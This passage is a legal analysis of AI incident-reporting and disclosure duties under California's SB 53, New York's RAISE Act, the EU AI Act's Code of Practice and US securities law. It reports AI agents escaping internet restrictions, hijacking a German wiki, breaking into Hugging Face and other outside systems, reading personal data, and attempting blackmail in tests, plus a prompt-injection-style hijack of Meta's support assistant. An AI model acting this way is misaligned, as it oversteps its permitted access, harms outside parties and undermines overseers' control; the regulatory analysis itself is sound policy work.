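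The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Neither company reported any death or injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report, even though most people would call the break-in a loss of control. The exception for tests of deception would not automatically protect OpenAI, because the agents were taking a hacking test. A regulator could argue that the agents used deceptive means to subvert the developer's controls when they got past an internet restriction and coordinated on a hijacked server. OpenAI could answer that getting through a barrier does not deceive anybody. The statute does not define "deceptive techniques", but its wording slightly favors OpenAI, since the legislature could have written "any techniques".

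### Deadlines and penalties

Under the statute, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The summary in the committee's analysis instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself. This difference would decide whether a report was on time in a case like Anthropic's January break-in, which the company discovered in August.

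If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services. This shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody has already been hurt. A developer that has only learned from a test that its model could soon kill people has no 24-hour duty under SB 53, though injury law may impose other duties.

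The report is short. The state's form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use. A developer can amend its report if it learns more later, so it has little reason to wait for a complete investigation. Members of the public can also report incidents, which could have mattered in the wiki case if the event had been serious enough.

These reports are also exempt from the public records law, so outsiders won't see them. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

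A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden misleading statement or departs from its own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue of any company that qualifies as large, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a public lawsuit could cost a developer more than the fine.

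### How the legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. During 2025 the legislature narrowed the bill further in response to its opponents. The committee's analysis lists the changes, several of which directly reduced what the state or the public would learn about bad results.

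Lawmakers limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also replaced public disclosure of assessments of internally used models with the confidential summaries. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature each year.

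The requirement to describe testing also became looser. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects summaries of successive drafts, shows that an earlier version required a safety protocol describing "in specific detail" how the developer tested for catastrophic risks. The final version requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" a list of topics.

Some industry groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill even after the cuts, while Anthropic and a coalition of safety and civil society groups supported it. Narrow definitions have advantages, because a duty to report every worrying score would send a small state office a flood of results it might not be able to interpret and give companies a reason to run fewer tests. But the cuts also conflict with the statute's stated purpose. The legislature found that incident reports will help the government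 respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Developers find emerging capabilities mainly through tests, and the final definition of an incident excludes almost everything that tests find.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds for developers, its definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of critical safety incident, including the exception for tests designed to elicit deception. So if California's incident rule doesn't require a developer to report a test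 result, New York's usually won't either.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a developer to delay by calling its investigation unfinished. California's law uses the word "discovering", which leaves a company more room to argue that it had only suspicions. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger matches California's, and Wiley reads the New York act as requiring the 72-hour report as well.

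New York's framework duty is also stricter as written. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its protections and its use of outside testers. California lists the same ten topics but requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. Kodama and Chen (2026) also conclude in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for staff at AI companies, that New York requires more detailed frameworks. How much more detail is uncertain, because the act does not define "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and its view of frameworks that give little detail will matter.

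That office has more power than its Californian counterpart. Developers must submit internal-use summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, while in California they can set another reasonable schedule themselves. According to Wiley, the office can also issue regulations that add reporting or publication requirements, including on what developers must provide after an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, and the act gives private parties no right to sue.

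Once RAISE is in force, a developer that operates in both states will have to meet New York's earlier deadline. It could then send California much the same report, about 12 days before California's deadline.

### Other states

Illinois has the third law of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's version lists the same four kinds of incident and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting them. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the reporting and audit requirements do not start until January 1, 2028.

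| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the deadline | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | Reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
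| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |

Of the three states' reporting duties, only California's is in force in December 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, lists only these three states as having frontier laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Connecticut may be a fourth. Its SB 5, a broad AI law that began to phase in on October 1, 2026, has provisions on frontier developers, according to National Law Review's *SB 5*, but the institute does not list Connecticut.

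A Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

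### Will federal law replace the state rules?

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so there is no general federal requirement to file reports like those under SB 53. It also has not passed a law that preempts (overrides) the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a government contract might block a report.

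The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states by other means. An executive order of December 11, 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband funding to states whose laws it considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, which argues that neither the president nor the agency has authority to cancel state laws. No court has yet settled the question, and a developer that stopped reporting to California because of the order would be taking a serious risk.

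Support in Congress for preempting state AI laws has been weakening. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft with a three-year ban in June 2026, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

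The two then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers above the same 10^26 threshold and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE. But on November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. The full text is not yet out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and a bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must start again.

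Supporters of preemption want one national set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that differing definitions and requirements burden companies that operate nationwide, especially smaller ones. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate is poor evidence about the cost of a few reports from the largest developers, because it relies on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. The argument about differing definitions is also weak here, because the three frontier laws share most of their wording. It would be stronger if New York's new office added its own requirements or if other states wrote different definitions.

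The states' supporters answer that somebody must act because Congress has not. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), so their laws would already come close to a national standard. Opponents of a temporary ban add that the technology changes too fast for states to wait. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel in Washington on December 1 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). But Fiefia also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks SB 53 and RAISE address. The two sides may therefore be closer to agreement on these laws than on the rest of AI regulation, provided that Congress replaces any reporting duty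 it removes with one at least as strong.

A federal minimum standard would still leave courts or regulators to decide whether federal or state law is more protective. For example, a federal rule might allow 15 days for reports but cover dangerous test results that hurt nobody, while New York's law requires reports within 72 hours but covers fewer events. Neither would be stricter in every respect, and a developer might have to comply with both.

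## What must developers report in the European Union?

The European Union's regulator sees far more of a developer's test results than California's government does. Most of the largest developers have signed a code that commits them to giving the regulator every evaluation result relevant to a model's most serious risks, even if the model has never hurt anyone. The public sees at most a summary of these results.

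### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company that puts a model on the market, usually its developer. Systemic risk is, roughly, a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires these providers to:

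- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Incident reports go to the European Commission's AI Office.

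Article 55 does not specify what makes an evaluation good or how long a delay may be, so the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments, each with detailed measures. Signing gives a developer a ready-made way to argue that it complies with the Act, although by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

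The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, as Arab48 reports. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them.

### What the AI Office receives at release

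A signatory must first give the AI Office its safety framework, without redactions, within five business days of approving it. The same deadline applies to every update. The framework must set measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer whose model reaches the top of its scale could therefore fail to meet this requirement. With Astra at Critical, OpenAI would need a higher level.

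The developer must then submit a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may redact the report only where national security law requires. The report must contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
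- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- any available reports by independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

The comparison with and without safeguards is close to what Bowen and colleagues asked companies to publish, although here only the regulator is sure to see it. The random samples make it harder for developers to show only flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

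A bad score that a developer could leave out of its Californian summary will usually belong in this report. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, including risks from misalignment. The test in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked tempting security systems is directly relevant to loss of control. OpenAI could argue that the test was too artificial to be relevant, but it would have to defend that view if the AI Office asked why it left the test out.

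The developer must also justify its decision to go ahead with a model. Under the Code, it may develop, sell or use the model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and failures of its safeguards. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can choose lenient ones, but the AI Office can read its reasoning.

A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report explaining why it accepted the risk. The model can be on sale during this delay, even though the regulator has not yet seen the underlying test results.

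Models that are never released are a larger gap, because developers don't have to file a model report for them. The AI Office gets some warning from reports on released models, which must outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. But California may learn of a dangerous unreleased model first, because it receives regular summaries on internal use.

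Signatories have to disclose much less to the public. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out commercial secrets and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary of the model report if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

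### What happens when the reasons weaken

Unlike California's law, the Code requires a developer to update its model report after release if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has become materially weaker. Possible grounds include a change in the model's capabilities or behaviour, a serious incident, a near miss, or evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

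For example, Anthropic discovered that its biological filters had been off for contractors. If a model report had relied on the risk rating that the company later corrected, this discovery would probably have required Anthropic to update the report.

The developer must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem and send it within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

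Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year, checking whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and recording every departure and the reason for it. The Code requires them to send the AI Office any resulting changes to the framework but not the review itself, so a developer could record its own breach without automatically reporting it.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

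Serious incidents have fixed deadlines. Samwald and colleagues set them according to the harm the model directly or indirectly led to:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

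The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, or was reasonably likely to have been, so it can't wait for proof. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, 2026, so its report would have been due by July 25. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer must send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that lacks some of this information must still report, because it can record what it does not yet know.

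These rules cover some harms that California's leave out. The ten-day deadline can apply if a chatbot contributes to one user's suicide, but a single death falls far short of California's definition of catastrophic risk. The Code also has no exception for incidents during evaluations.

The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report a doubtful case, but it does not promise immunity. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares the approach to EU rules on data breaches, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions. The firm cautions that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

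It is harder to say when an incident is serious. The Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague. Cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's list, although the Code gives them a five-day deadline. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over other readings, so a developer might argue that a break-in counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms. Theft of personal data could meet that condition, but a break-in that takes and damages nothing might not.

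### Did OpenAI have to report the German wiki?

OpenAI's agents did no known serious harm when they took over the German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compared the episode with the harms listed in the Act. Nobody had died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights duties. He also thought that filling an abandoned site with chatter fell far short of serious property damage. On the known facts, he is probably right that the Act did not require an incident report.

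The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act, supports the same conclusion. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, an infringement of fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident" under the draft only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The guidance does not directly govern general-purpose models, but it interprets the same term.

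Accounts differ on whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. On September 7, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, had confirmed receiving one. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relays the same confirmation from Reuters and adds that Regnier would not say when the report arrived. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The confirmation from a named official is the stronger evidence. But a filing would not show that the law required one, since a company under public criticism has good reason to report an incident even when the law may not require it.

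Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed a report about Hugging Face but sent no formal report about RubyGems, which its agents had targeted in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm claims that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

The AI Office could still learn of the wiki incident through an updated model report. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Agents that escape their limits and coordinate on somebody else's website plausibly fit that definition, particularly since OpenAI's agents later did serious damage at Hugging Face. The near miss may involve a model other than the one in the report, as long as the two are similar, so an unreleased model's misconduct could weaken the safety case for one already on sale. However,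 there is no fixed deadline for updating the report on these grounds, and the developer is the first to judge whether its safety case has weakened.

### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Companies can also be fined for giving incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures, according to The Next Web.

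The fines apply to breaches of the Act, not of the voluntary Code. But a signatory that misses the Code's five-day deadline will find it hard to argue that it met the Act's requirement to report without undue delay.

Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data-protection company, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026) that an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty. Insiders can report violations anonymously, and companies that build on another developer's model can complain to the Commission. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover Article 55, so an outsider who discovers something like the wiki episode can't use it to complain that the developer failed to report it.

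The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. One set of requests dealt with security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The requests do not mean that the AI Office has found a violation, but it can evaluate the models itself if the answers are inadequate.

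The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Publishing a detailed account of an incident therefore did not satisfy the regulator.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Next Web points out that Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. But the Code requires incident reporting "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If courts hold that the Act does not cover unreleased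 models, Article 55 will not require developers to report harm those models cause during testing.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, has not closed this gap. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and the May agreement strengthened the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). The original proposal did not change the chapter containing Article 55, and press accounts of the wiki filing in September still describe the reporting duty in its original terms.

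## When does silence about a bad result mislead investors?

United States securities law gives shareholders no general right to hear about a bad test result. A developer must disclose a material bad result if leaving it out would make one of the developer's statements misleading, or if the developer is selling shares to the public and a disclosure rule covers the subject.

### When is a test result material?

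The Supreme Court set the standard for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders should have been told before voting on the sale of their company. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Disclosing it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder "might" find it important, because companies would bury shareholders in trivia to avoid liability.

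Most bad test results concern harm that may never happen. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) addresses when such uncertain events are material. Basic, a manufacturer, denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher merger price. The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on its probability and magnitude, in light of the company's whole activity. Merger talks can therefore be material long before the parties agree on a deal.

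Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion and its testers get past the biological safeguards on its main model. Its experts estimate a 2% chance that this will lead to a disaster, and a $50 billion cost to the company if it does. The expected loss is $1 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value. Another test reveals a flaw that has a 90% chance of delaying a minor product, which would cost $200 million. That expected loss is $180 million, so the possible disaster matters more even though it is much less likely.

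Courts weigh probability and magnitude, but they don't multiply the two and compare the result with a cut-off. Nobody could defend the 2% figure with much confidence, and many investors would care about a small chance of losing a quarter of the company's value, whatever the expected loss. If the chance of disaster were one in 50,000, a judge might well call it too remote to matter. The judge would also ask what the public already knew.

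*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) is the closest Supreme Court case to a dispute about test results. Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam, which brought in about 70% of its sales. Doctors told the company that some users had lost their sense of smell, but the company kept forecasting strong growth and publicly called such reports unfounded. Matrixx argued that the reports were immaterial because they were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so investors may reasonably do so too.

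A developer therefore can't dismiss a failure as immaterial just because it appeared in only a few runs. But the Court added that adverse reports aren't material merely because they exist, and that their source, content and context matter. A repeatable way to bypass the safeguards on a developer's best-selling model could easily be material, while a strange output from a discontinued research model probably would not be. The same result can be material for a company that sells little except AI models and immaterial for a conglomerate that earns most of its money from other businesses.

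### When does an incomplete statement become a half-truth?

A company does not have to disclose a result just because it is material. The Court in *Matrixx* noted that companies can limit what they must disclose by limiting what they say. In *Macquarie*, the fuel-storage case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. It is a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and a half-truth if he tells them he had dessert.

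If a developer never discusses its monitoring, keeping quiet about a failed monitor is a pure omission. A developer that tells investors that several layers of monitoring watch its models, while knowing that one layer has stopped working, has probably told them a half-truth. Intermediate cases are harder. For example, a list of five good test results may imply that there were no bad ones, or it may only illustrate the kinds of test the company runs, depending largely on how the company introduces it.

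Developers often phrase safety claims as opinions, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) determines when such a claim misleads. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. But an investor will assume the company had a reasonable basis for its opinion. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or knew the government took the opposite view, its statement can mislead by omission.

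The Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that weighs against their stated opinions, because investors know that opinions rest on mixed evidence. A company would not usually need to mention one junior lawyer's doubts. Likewise, a developer could call a model safe without reporting every tester's objection, but it would risk liability if it had run no relevant tests or if its own safety team had concluded that the model was unsafe.

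Anthropic overlooked missing filters on its contractor platforms when it issued a rating of "very low" risk in February 2026. The rating was not part of a share offering, but an investor who read it in a prospectus could argue under this rule that it implied the company had checked whether its filters were running. Anthropic could answer that no reader expects a company to examine every internal platform. The investor's argument seems stronger, because the rating was based partly on working filters.

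### Warnings about risks that have already happened

Listed companies use the "risk factors" section of their reports to warn investors about what could go wrong. A warning that something "could" happen may be a half-truth if it already has. The leading examples are two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

In March 2018, Google discovered a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that privacy failures could harm its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those reports. Google had fixed the flaw, but the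 court held that the repair did not make the flaw immaterial, because the business depended on users' trust.

The court went further in the 2023 Facebook case. Facebook's annual report had warned that improper access to user data could damage the company. According to the investors, Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained and used user data. A divided panel held that the warning could mislead even though Facebook did not yet know whether the episode would hurt its business. Both rulings came at an early stage, when the court had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, so neither established fraud.

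The rule is less settled outside the Ninth Circuit. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that other appeals courts apply it more narrowly and that the Supreme Court took up Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without a decision. The SEC has settled similar charges with Facebook for $100 million, Altaba (formerly Yahoo) for $35 million, and the publisher Pearson.

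Some AI test results fit these precedents better than others. A test in which a model breaks into an outsider's system fits well, because a developer that later warns its models could do this is presenting a past event as a possibility. The warning would be inaccurate even if the developer had meant the test to be harmless and had since corrected the faulty set-up, because the intrusion still happened.

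A warning about what a model might become able to do can also mislead investors if the model has already crossed that danger threshold. For example, a company that has concluded that its model can carry out advanced cyberattacks should not tell investors that its models "may one day" be able to.

A bad score is harder to classify. If a model tries to blackmail a fictional manager in a test, the harm that investors care about, a model coercing a real person and costing the company money, has not happened. The score is only evidence of how likely that harm is, so a warning that the model "could" blackmail someone may be accurate. But investors may take the warning as speculation about future technology, even though the developer may have seen its current product attempt blackmail in most runs of a test. The warning is more likely to mislead if the test resembled ordinary use and the wording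 suggests that nobody has yet observed the behaviour.

A company can avoid most of this trouble by admitting the past event. Tesla told investors in its February 2021 annual report, quoted by Allmendinger and colleagues, that its vehicles had been in accidents and that it expected more. After hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts in April 2026, the company was less direct and revised its existing warning only in general terms.

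### What must the company have known?

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must show that a statement was misleading and that the company intended to deceive or, as the appeals courts accept, acted recklessly. *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) requires the complaint to support an inference of such intent or recklessness that is at least as strong as any innocent explanation. Alphabet's investors met this standard largely because of the internal memo. A file of test transcripts that nobody has read would help investors much less, and *Jackson v. Abernathy* limits how far they can rely on what employees uninvolved in the statement knew.

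This gives companies an incentive to avoid putting warnings in writing. The SEC can partly counteract it by bringing some fraud charges for negligence alone and by penalising poor internal reporting, as it did at First American.

The rule is much stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement with the SEC, which for most American companies is Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus for investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material misstatement in the registration statement even if it made an honest mistake. Directors, underwriters and the executives who sign can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence.

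Section 11 also covers some pure omissions, as the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*. A company is liable if it leaves out a material fact that the rules require it to include. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky, and Item 303 requires it to discuss known trends and uncertainties. A prospectus that omits a serious test failure could therefore violate Section 11 even if every sentence in it is true.

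Section 11 still limits investors' claims. A court judges the registration statement as of the date it took effect, so a test failed a month later does not make the statement false. Investors must trace their shares to the offering. The damages formula caps the starting price at the offering price, so investors can claim little while the shares trade above it.

Companies get some protection for predictions. Under a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995, a company isn't liable to private plaintiffs for a forward-looking statement if it identified the statement as such and gave meaningful warnings with it, or if the plaintiffs can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that a newcomer has no past public reports against which investors could check its forecasts. Courts have a similar doctrine, "bespeaks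 caution", which can protect a prediction even in an initial public offering if it came with specific warnings. Neither protects a statement about the present, such as "our monitors are working".

A listed company must file annual and quarterly reports, but it has no general duty to report a bad result between them. SEC rules from 2023 require a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but they cover only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. The rules would probably cover the theft of a model's weights from a listed developer, but they might not apply if the developer's model broke into somebody else's network.

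Private companies do not file these reports, and Section 11 does not apply to their private share sales, but Rule 10b-5 does. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its technology could do. A private AI developer that makes its safety record look better to investors than it is risks similar charges. Silence is generally allowed, but executives and other insiders who know a material fact must disclose it or refrain from trading. An executive who sells shares after learning of an undisclosed test failure may therefore commit fraud even without making any statement.

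| | Listed company's ordinary statements | Initial public offering | Private share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule for investors' suits | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
| Liability for a pure omission | Generally no | Yes, if a rule required the fact | Generally no |
| State of mind needed | Intent or recklessness | None for the company | Intent or recklessness |
| Safe harbour for predictions | Yes | No | No |

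### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's 2026 offering was subject to the strictest of these rules. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement, which let the SEC begin its review before the document was public. The company released the public version on October 26 and listed its shares in November.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a draft of the filing that Reuters saw in September. The public version had 93, out of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had used about 38 pages in its own prospectus. Length alone does not protect a company, because a long list of possible risks can still hide one that has already happened.

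Anthropic did report its most serious incidents as past events. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes Anthropic's account of how a set-up error let four models reach real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One of the models used a stored password to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic told investors it had found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

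Anthropic had probably already disclosed these failures, although NDTV calls them previously undisclosed. Their number and cause match the break-ins that Anthropic made public between July and September. By including them, Anthropic avoided Facebook's problem, because a reader who saw the warning that AI agents might break into other computer systems could also learn that some already had.

The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, and had paused some riskier training environments after the break-ins. It warned that such pauses for safety could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind competitors. Materiality was designed for this kind of consequence, because investors can weigh a month's delay more easily than a percentage on a misalignment test.

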